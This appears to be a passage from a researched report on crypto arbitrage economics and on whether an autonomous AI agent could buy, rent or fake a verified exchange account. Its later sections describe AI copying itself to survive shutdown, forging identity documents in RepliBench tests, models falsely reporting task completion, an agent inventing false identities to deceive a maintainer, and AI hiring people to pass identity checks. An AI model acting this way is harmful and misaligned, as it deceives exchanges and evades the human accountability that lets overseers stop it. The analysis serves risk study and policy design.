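Price movement can wipe out either trader's profit. A fall of 0.15% on the centralised exchange before the sale would cost $300, all the retail trader had left after fees. Selling there first avoids this risk, but the purchase from the pool may then fail. *Second Thoughts* (Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) simulated a cautious trader whose pool trades succeed 35% of the time. When results came every second instead of every 12 seconds, the trader made 535% more arbitrage trades, which suggests that the risk of waiting deters traders from many otherwise attractive trades.

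### Why a retail account isn't enough

The large firm's fee in the example is realistic. *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (Wu, Sui and colleagues, 2025) assumes that professional arbitrageurs pay Binance's lowest rate, 0.01725%. Customers have to trade a lot to get discounts like this. The trading firm Wintermute, for example, averaged about $3.9 billion a month in the on-chain half of these arbitrages alone.

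A personal account bought from a stranger would attract attention long before it reached that level. The exchange might ask where the money came from, call the named owner back for a face check or require a business account. A verified retail account lets a trader attempt this kind of arbitrage but not compete at it, and trading enough to get lower fees makes the account harder to keep.

Some firms have another advantage that an exchange account can't provide. Wintermute and SCP, two leading arbitrageurs, each had ties to a block builder. Wu and colleagues estimate that the firms paid these builders nearly 90% of the arbitrage revenue they earned in the builders' blocks. An independent trader who bid that much would lose the money, but these firms were partly paying themselves. SCP's builder made about $67 million in profit over the study period, around six times what SCP itself earned from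 arbitrage in that builder's blocks.

### Who makes money from it?

The blockchain shows only one half of each arbitrage, so researchers have to infer the rest. They look for trades that went privately to a builder, came first in their pool and involved coins that centralised exchanges also list. This method can miss some arbitrage and include trades made for other reasons.

In an early large-scale estimate covering September 2022 to October 2023, Heimbach and colleagues identified $132 billion of likely arbitrage, nearly 30% of all trading on Ethereum's five biggest decentralised exchanges. Eleven addresses accounted for more than 80% of that arbitrage, and some appeared to have the same owner.

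On 16 October 2023, for example, ether rose on Binance from about $1,565 to $1,575 within seconds. The next block contained 26 likely arbitrage trades in ether, bitcoin and other coins, worth about $6 million. An arbitrageur linked to the block's builder made 23 of them and paid 11.15 ether for inclusion, which more than covered the 10.32 ether the builder had bid to have its block chosen.

Wu and colleagues estimated revenue as well as volume for August 2023 to March 2025. They attributed about 7.2 million arbitrages to 19 major traders, with estimated revenue of $233.8 million after exchange and basic network fees. The traders paid about $144 million of this to builders and kept about $90 million. The researchers describe these estimates as upper bounds because they don't account for how a large sale would move the centralised exchange's price.

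The three biggest traders took 73% of the revenue over the whole period and about 90% by early 2025. They relied on volume rather than large margins, and Wintermute's median profit was $1.65 per trade.

The revenue came from trades worth $241.7 billion, so it averaged just under 0.10% of their value. At a retail fee of 0.10% instead of 0.01725%, the traders would have paid about $200 million more in fees, leaving $34 million of revenue before any payments to builders. A real retail trader would skip the least profitable trades, but the calculation shows how much this business depends on low fees.

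Fees matter less for obscure coins, where price gaps are wider. The smallest of the 19 traders made about $200,000 from $35.5 million of trades. A retail fee would have cost it about $29,000 more, or twice that if each arbitrage took two trades on the centralised exchange. This suggests a small trader with an ordinary account could make money in this part of the market. But selling a rarely traded coin can push its price down sharply, so the profit estimates are less reliable for these coins. Many smaller traders also dropped out, and only 12 of the 19 were still active by October 2024.

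More recent research also finds that a few traders dominate. *Order Flow Exclusivity and Value Extraction Mechanisms* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined data up to August 2025 and identified 322 trading programs that did this kind of arbitrage or traded between blockchains. Together they paid builders 91,483 ether, 56% of it from the top two.

Ladóczki, Rásonyi and Tapolcai (2026), in *Where Does MEV Really Come From?*, looked at one large ether pool in September 2025. Standard detection methods classified about 30% of its trading volume as arbitrage with centralised exchanges. Their model, which allows for sudden price jumps, estimates that the pool should attract a share closer to 60%, though this is not a count of actual trades. In one jump in December 2024, ether rose from $3,542 to $3,640 in a second, a much bigger gap than the one in the example above.

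### How much can a trader do without an account in late 2026?

Decentralised exchanges have become a much better substitute, especially for derivatives. The main product is the perpetual future, a contract that tracks an asset's price and never expires. It lets traders bet on the price rising or falling with more money than they put down.

Hyperliquid is the largest decentralised exchange for these contracts and runs its order book on its own blockchain. On 4 October 2026 it had a record 11.8% of the world's open interest in perpetual futures (the value of contracts that traders hadn't yet closed), according to bloomingbit's *Hyperliquid Perpetual Futures Market Share Nears 12%, Hits Record High* (2026). In the last full week of November it handled $65.3 billion in trades, or about $9.3 billion a day, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Perpetual Volume Falls 16.8%* (2026).

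Trading there can be cheap. In July 2026, the average difference between the best buying and selling prices for bitcoin was 0.002%, or $4 on a $200,000 trade before fees, according to data in Zhai's *Public Trader Identity* (2026).

Decentralised exchanges have gained share in ordinary buying and selling too. They handled $279 billion in September 2026, about a quarter of centralised exchanges' volume, according to EconoTimes' *DEXs Accounted for 19.8% of Combined CEX and DEX Spot Volume*. The 2024 Bank of Canada note put that ratio below 15%. But the increase doesn't show how many people have stopped needing accounts, because some of the volume is the on-chain half of arbitrage by firms that also trade on centralised exchanges.

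Hyperliquid might replace the centralised exchange in that arbitrage. A trader who has just bought ether from a pool could bet against ether there with a perpetual future, which would offset any loss on the coins. Hyperliquid typically processes a new block in less than a tenth of a second, so speed would not rule this out. It is unclear how many traders already do this, because the studies above generally assume that the second trade is on a centralised exchange.

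The substitute has some drawbacks:

- **More collateral.** A common strategy is to buy a coin and sell its perpetual future, then collect the regular payments that buyers of the future often make to sellers. *Dynamic Collateral Control for Permissionless Spot Perpetual Basis Trading* (2026) finds that this takes more collateral on Hyperliquid than on Binance for every coin it studied.
- **Less privacy.** Every order on Hyperliquid is public and carries a wallet address. Zhai found that the traders whose orders best anticipated price movements tended to stay ahead, and that watching them improved very short-term price forecasts. A successful trader can spread orders over several wallets, but otherwise gives useful information to rivals.
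- **Losses shared with winners.** On 10 October 2025, falling prices forced Hyperliquid to close $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. According to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026), the exchange took $704.6 million from profitable traders to cover a shortfall of $304.5 million.

Centralised exchanges have also won back some business. Decentralised exchanges handled about 45% of trading in perpetual futures on shares, commodities and other conventional assets in December 2025, but only 13% in August 2026, according to CoinMarketCap's *RWA Perpetuals* (2026). Binance handled about half of the total over the whole period. Gate, a centralised exchange, sponsored the report.

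Regulation could also bring identity checks to decentralised exchanges. In November 2026, the chairman of the US derivatives regulator described two licensing routes that would let Hyperliquid into the American market and ruled out a special exemption, according to *CFTC chair outlines two paths for Hyperliquid's US entry* (Stephanie, 2026). A licensed American service would probably have to check its customers' identities.

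For now, identity checks are hardest to avoid when moving money into the banking system. Traders can make a profit on a decentralised exchange without identifying themselves, but they receive it in cryptocurrency. They can spend it in that form, but they usually need a verified account to turn it into ordinary money, unless they use an unlicensed cash desk.

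## Could an autonomous AI get and keep such an account?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to plan and carry out tasks. An agent that holds cryptocurrency and has no human responsible for it can already trade on a decentralised exchange with only a private key. A centralised exchange would ask whose account it is, and the agent could not pass this check by answering truthfully. It could still try to buy or rent an account, as people do.

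*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as an AI system that acquires the resources it needs to keep running and acts without continuing human involvement. The paper describes four levels through which an AI might become one. At level 1, the agent can use software tools but depends on a human sponsor's accounts and money. At level 2, it has its own funds and earns enough to pay for itself. At level 3, it can also copy itself to new computers, so shutting down one copy doesn't end it. At level 4, it can rewrite its own strategies and code when conditions change.

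An exchange account could already be useful at level 2, where the agent has to meet this condition:

Expected revenue ≥ cost of running the model + software tools + computing and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

A verified account might increase the agent's revenue by making its trades cheaper, but relying on it would also make the agent vulnerable. Qu and colleagues note that a level 2 agent still depends on a particular host or on an account tied to someone's identity, so closing that account can disable the agent no matter how much money it has.

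An AI has less use for a verified account than most criminals do. A launderer usually wants to get money into a bank, the step where identity checks are hardest to avoid. An AI mainly has to pay for computing, and some providers of language models and cloud services accept cryptocurrency. A verified account would therefore mostly give it better trading, which decentralised exchanges increasingly offer too.

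### Agents that trade for an identified owner

An AI agent that trades on its owner's account is a different case, and exchanges now encourage it. In May 2026, Bybit (2026), a large exchange, introduced sub-accounts that keep an AI agent's funds apart from the rest of the customer's money. Coinbase followed in June, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Lets User Connects AI Agents to Trading Accounts* (2026). The Defiant's *Coinbase Gives AI Agents Their Own Accounts to Trade and Pay* explains that the customer links an existing Coinbase account, sets spending limits and gives access to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude.

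Binance also uses a dedicated sub-account. Agents can trade there, including in futures, with permissions that the customer controls (Finance Magnates' *Binance Creates Operating System for Agents as AI Trading Moves Beyond APIs*). Kraken built a trading tool for agents because they made too many mistakes with its ordinary programming interface. Alex Svanevik, who runs the blockchain analytics firm Nansen, expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028, according to Ang (2026), in *Who's trading your crypto?*

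None of this makes the AI a customer. Kraken's *Terms of Service*, updated in June 2026, are an agreement with an individual or an entity acting through an authorised individual. They forbid customers to share an account or use it for another person's benefit, and they treat everything that happens in the account as the customer's own act. The American broker Robinhood says its customers are "solely responsible" for how their agents are built and what those agents do, according to Adoni's *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* (2026). The law firm Cahill points out in *A Ghost at the Table* (2026) that centralised exchanges have to connect each account to a real-world identity and hold its owner responsible.

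These services make an AI on a bought account slightly less conspicuous. Many customers already traded through software, so automated trading was never good evidence that the owner no longer controlled the account. Now even an account where a language model makes every decision can be legitimate.

An authorised agent might also go on trading after the customer who connected it dies or loses interest, leaving a verified account that nobody supervises. The agent would then be able to trade on an exchange that checks identity without having bought an account, but only until the exchange asked to see the owner's face or the agent's access expired. The account would still have an owner on file who had agreed to be responsible for it, or heirs with a claim to the money.

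Crimes committed with AI tools show what the tools can do when a person directs them. They are weaker evidence about what an AI could do by itself, because the person may have handled the steps that the software couldn't. For example, the people who bought forged documents from OnlyFake used software to make them, but humans planned the crimes, took the profits and could go to prison.

### Could an AI pass the check itself?

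The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a simple version of this in 2025 as part of *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations of the skills an AI would need to copy itself across the internet and stay running. In one, the AI had to generate a selfie and a matching photo of a made-up identity card that would fool a simple KYC system.

All seven models that AISI tested failed. They often tried to draw the card with basic graphics code, but the results were far too crude. Other attempts used image-generation software, sometimes with manual edits. AISI concluded that models would face significant barriers to using traditional finance "without human enablers".

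The result is now old. Better image generators came out soon after the test, and AISI expected later models to do much better. On other tasks in the benchmark, some models refused, skipped parts that seemed unethical or falsely reported that they had finished. A model can therefore fail a RepliBench task because it is unwilling rather than unable, although the crude identity cards suggest that inability was the main problem here.

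AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives newer results for 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and two models had exceeded 60% by summer 2025. AISI doesn't give a separate result for the KYC task, so the improvement could have come entirely from other skills, such as renting computers. The newest models in the report date from October 2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since.

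An AI that passed the KYC task would still be some way from having a working account, because the task asked for two still images and many exchanges also require a liveness check. AISI says that its evaluations are simplified and that success on them doesn't guarantee success in a real setting. However, FinCEN's 2024 warning about AI-generated identities suggests that people using AI tools had already got past some real checks before AISI's test, which every model failed.

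A human criminal has an advantage at this stage because he can appear on camera himself with a forged document, or open an account in his own name if he isn't under sanctions. An AI has to fabricate everything, including the face, or find a person to go through the check.

The trade in verified accounts makes it easy to find a person to pass the identity check. AISI's conclusion applies to an AI "without human enablers", but dealers sell accounts for which a human has already passed the check. Buying one depends more on other skills that AISI tested. In 2025, models were already good at handling cryptocurrency transactions and had some success at persuading simulated people to give them money.

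### Hiring people through software

An AI might also recruit the human directly. In February 2026 a website opened where AI agents could post paid tasks for people. For *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) downloaded all 303 tasks publicly visible there on 20 February. They independently judged whether each task looked abusive, then settled their disagreements.

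Of the 303 tasks, 99 came through software channels rather than the website's ordinary pages. Eight involved credential or account fraud, at a median price of $13 per worker. Another four involved impersonating someone professionally. The clearest of these offered $60 an hour to a software engineer who would use another person's profile in job interviews and daily meetings.

The $13 is close to what CertiK found people charging to take a single identity check, but some of the eight tasks asked workers to create email and phone accounts, which is much easier than passing KYC. One task offered $150 for each verified account at a financial platform, about the lowest price that dealers quoted to CoinDesk in 2021.

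Five more tasks, all from software channels, paid people a few dollars to register with cryptocurrency or financial platforms and pass KYC so the poster could collect referral bonuses. Mehta and Deshkumar don't report that these workers had to hand over their accounts, but the tasks suggest that someone can use software to recruit people to pass identity checks for very little money.

It is much less clear that an AI was doing the recruiting. A human can post through a software channel, and an agent's owner can approve each task before it is posted. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which is unusual for someone typing by hand but easy to do with a simple script. Mehta and Deshkumar cite the account-fraud and impersonation tasks as evidence that malicious humans were using the site. They found only suggestive evidence of AI agents acting in ways their owners hadn't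 approved.

The workers had no good way to tell whether a poster was human either. The website labelled the poster as human for 300 of the 303 tasks, including all 99 that came through software channels. An AI that hires people through such a site therefore needs little effort to pass as human.

This kind of site helps an AI more than an established criminal gang, which may already have recruiters. An AI has no friends or relatives to ask and can't approach a student outside a university. But the site's openness also makes it risky to use for fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar searched the tasks for phrases about creating accounts and found eight matching tasks, all of them abusive. Their search would probably work less well on new tasks, because they wrote the search rule after reading these tasks and posters could learn to use vaguer language.

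### Could an AI buy an account?

Buying a ready-made account seems easier than faking an identity or recruiting a mule. Dealers sell through online chats, accept cryptocurrency and have little reason to ask who the buyer is, so a typical purchase doesn't require the buyer to have a body.

An AI could pay a dealer about as easily as a human criminal could. It may be better at negotiating, since it can bargain in many languages, at any hour and with several dealers at once. It can also quickly compare a seller's documents with public records, which might expose a forgery like the company papers in Resistant AI's test purchase.

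Criminal law also deters an AI less, because nobody can imprison it. That difference may not matter much, since police rarely identify the buyers of accounts. The seller and the named owner can still be prosecuted, and a seller who knew the customer was an AI might worry about drawing extra attention.

The price would be a bigger obstacle for an AI with little money than for a scam group that moves millions. Qu and colleagues cite a system that costs about a dollar an hour to run in some configurations. At that rate, $300, Resistant AI's rough average price for an account, would pay for 12.5 days of operation. If the seller took the money and disappeared, an AI with only a few hundred dollars might not be able to try again.

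Human buyers get cheated too, and neither they nor an AI can sue. Escrow protects both in the same way. But an experienced criminal may know which dealers deliver, have partners who will vouch for them, or be able to track down a seller who cheats them. An AI starts out unknown to dealers. It could build a reputation under a username, but a dealer who knows that usernames can be bought may not give that reputation much weight.

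The AI would also have to be willing to buy an account. Developers train their models to refuse many illegal requests. Qu and colleagues expect this training to make crime less likely but not to rule it out, especially if an agent runs for a long time and illegal work pays better. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber-security test in July 2026 in which an agent, without being told to, created false online identities to deceive a software maintainer. No financial account was involved.

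If an AI runs on a commercial model, the model's developer can also notice what it is doing and cut off access, a risk that a human criminal doesn't face. An AI that runs on a freely available model avoids this, but someone still has to provide the computers. In late 2025, AISI estimated that freely available models were four to eight months behind the best commercial ones.

### Could it keep one?

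Keeping an account is harder because the named owner can still reclaim it and its balance. A human buyer faces the same risk, but someone who needs an account for years may be able to rely on people they know, as Babak Zanjani's network did with his sister and his partner.

An AI has no relatives to lend it an account, and it can't hold workers in a compound, as prosecutors suggest the scam network at OKX may have done. It has to depend on strangers whose only reason to cooperate is money, and that reason weakens as the balance grows and there is more to steal. An admirer might lend it an account for free, but that person would be the account's named owner and, under terms like Kraken's, responsible for everything the AI did there.

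Renting gives the owner a reason to stay honest for longer. An AI could be a reliable renter because it can pay on time every week and keep exact records. KELA found flat fees for Brazilian bank accounts that come to roughly $40 to $100 a week. If an AI costs a dollar an hour to run around the clock, or $168 a week, rent at that level would add between a quarter and three fifths to its expenses. Exchange accounts may cost more or less to rent.

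If the exchange asks for another face check, an AI and a human buyer have the same problem, because neither has the named owner's face. Either can pay the owner to appear, if the owner is still reachable, or try a synthetic video. An AI may be able to make the video faster, but a human can use the same software. The AI is at a further disadvantage if the exchange asks for a live conversation with whoever is trading, because a human controller can at least appear in person.

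Written questions are less difficult. A capable AI can write a consistent explanation of where its money came from, and so can a human with an AI's help. In both cases the explanation is false, and the exchange can check it against bank records or the coins' history on the blockchain.

A freeze would hurt an AI more than it would hurt some human buyers. A barred trader who used legally earned savings might hire a lawyer and try to recover them, but would have to admit to using a false identity. Qu and colleagues point out that legal systems don't recognise AI software as an independent legal actor. An AI can't file a claim in its own name, so it would need a human to claim the money, and that human could keep it.

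### Why a company doesn't solve the problem

A human controller can reduce this danger by putting the account in the name of a company they own. This works much less well for an AI, which can't legally own the shares.

An AI can't legally own a company. If it paid a stranger to set one up and open an exchange account, the stranger would be the company's only legal owner, rather than a nominee concealing the real one. The stranger could take the whole balance, and a court would have little reason to object.

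American law has become slightly more favourable to AIs. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) explains that Wyoming and Tennessee recognise companies whose members govern them through software. These laws don't give software the right to own a company, and an exchange like Binance would still expect at least one person to appear on behalf of such a company.

### How long would the account have to last?

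The risk of losing the balance limits what an account is worth to a trader. As an illustration, suppose an AI keeps $10,000 in a bought account and earns $100 a month more there than it could have on decentralised exchanges. Suppose also that it loses the entire balance if the owner takes the account back or the exchange freezes it.

| Chance of losing the account each month | Chance it lasts a year | Expected monthly loss | Gain or loss after $100 of extra profit |
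|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 94% | $50 | $50 gain |
| 1% | 89% | $100 | Break even |
| 5% | 54% | $500 | $400 loss |
| 10% | 28% | $1,000 | $900 loss |

The table leaves out the price of the account. If the account costs $300, spreading that over a year adds $25 a month to the AI's costs, and the monthly risk has to stay below 0.75%. Keeping more money in the account doesn't help much, because the expected loss grows along with the extra profit. Splitting the money among ten accounts makes a total loss less likely, but it leaves the expected loss on the balance unchanged and multiplies the purchase cost by ten.

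It is unclear how long bought accounts usually last. ZeroFox's analyst described buyers who treat them as disposable, which suggests that many wouldn't last long enough for this kind of trading. The assumed extra return of 1% a month is also generous, since most of the arbitrage that requires a centralised exchange goes to large firms, which pay lower fees than ordinary account holders.

The same calculation applies to a human trader with the same account. An AI is worse off only to the extent that its accounts are riskier, which they probably are if it has to rely on strangers.

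An AI that only wanted to convert some coins and withdraw them would, like the scam network at OKX, leave little in the account for the named owner to steal. It could treat the account's price as a transaction cost. But decentralised exchanges can also swap one cryptocurrency for another, so such an account would usually be worthwhile only if the AI needed ordinary money or a coin that was hard to trade elsewhere.

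Qu and colleagues argue that an AI can survive attempts to shut it down if it creates new copies faster than others remove them. This reasoning doesn't apply well to exchange accounts, because a copy of a program is easy to replace, but the AI loses its balance when an exchange freezes an account. Replacing accounts quickly would let the AI keep trading but wouldn't prevent these losses.

### Would "Know Your Agent" rules stop it?

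Several proposals would extend identity checks to AI agents. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, divides "Know Your Agent" into five checks:

- **Identity:** who operates the agent, and which person or company is legally behind it?
- **Capability:** what can the agent do, and which model and tools does it use?
- **Authority:** what may it do, and how much may it spend?
- **Provenance:** which instruction, data and software led to a particular action?
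- **Recourse:** who can stop the agent, dispute what it did or put things right?

Gong stresses the difference between capability and authority. An agent may be able to move $1 million, but that doesn't mean its owner has allowed it to. An exchange that knew the owner's limits could refuse an order that exceeded them, even if the agent had the right password. This would help with the authorised agents that exchanges now accept, which might misunderstand their instructions or act on a malicious message.

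Arbel and colleagues make the more ambitious proposal of creating "algorithmic corporations", legal entities that AIs would run but identifiable humans would own. Each would have a digital certificate that anyone dealing with the corporation could check in a public register in milliseconds. The register could also list what a particular agent was allowed to do. If something went wrong, investigators could trace the agent's action to the human owners, much as KYC lets them trace a payment to a customer.

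The proposal also gives AIs a reason to cooperate. An algorithmic corporation could hold property and make contracts, so an AI that ran one would have safer access to money and computing than one that operated secretly. Arbel and colleagues expect businesses to prefer dealing with registered agents because the businesses could sue the corporation. An AI that now must choose between a stranger's account and no account might lawfully operate through a corporation instead, if a human were willing to own it.

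Arbel and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary registration wouldn't be enough. A deceptive agent can present false credentials. Some businesses, such as those that handle illegal goods or launder money, would rather not know whom they are dealing with, and others would avoid checking because of the expense. Registration also doesn't help strangers whom an AI harms without doing business with them. The proposal therefore includes laws that would require agents to register and businesses to check their credentials, and would penalize those that didn't.

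These laws would still have trouble catching an AI that uses a bought account. Under the proposal, people who act for themselves would face the same checks as today. The named owner's documents support the exchange's belief that its customer is human, so it has no reason to ask for an agent's certificate. The AI would face only ordinary KYC unless it declared itself, in which case the new rules would apply.

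The requirement for a human owner has the same weakness as existing company registers. A person could agree to own an algorithmic corporation for a fee and ignore what it did. Investigators would at least have someone to hold responsible, but that person would be the equivalent of a nominee director, and the AI might already have moved the money.

Gong cites research which found that many registrations in a blockchain-based register of AI agents were placeholders rather than working agents. Such a register can show that someone created an entry, but an exchange would have to do its own checks before trusting the agent behind it.

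Regulators haven't settled who is responsible when something goes wrong, even with an authorised agent. Adoni's article, published in August 2026, says that brokers had started connecting agents to their platforms only about six months earlier and that no specific legislation existed yet. According to the article, future rules probably won't put all the blame on the customer the way Robinhood does. Making exchanges share the liability would give them a reason to check declared agents more carefully. To catch undeclared agents, they would still have to notice that the named owner wasn't in control, which they would do the same way whether the controller was a person or a program.

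### Has it happened?

As of December 2026, no AI operating without an accountable human is publicly known to have bought or rented a verified exchange account. In April, Qu and colleagues wrote of the "current absence" of fully self-sovereign agents, which they attributed partly to the difficulty such agents have in earning more than they cost to run. The closest examples they describe, such as the chatbot Truth Terminal, have their own cryptocurrency wallets. Most of these projects depend on a single source of income, typically the launch of a "meme coin", a cryptocurrency based on a joke or internet trend.

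The lack of a known case is weak evidence that no autonomous AI has obtained and kept such an account. An exchange that investigated one would find a real person's documents and a record of automated trades, which it could easily mistake for the work of a human buyer with trading software. The seller might never have known the buyer was an AI. If the exchange froze the account and nobody complained, it couldn't tell whether the controller was a program or a criminal afraid to come forward.
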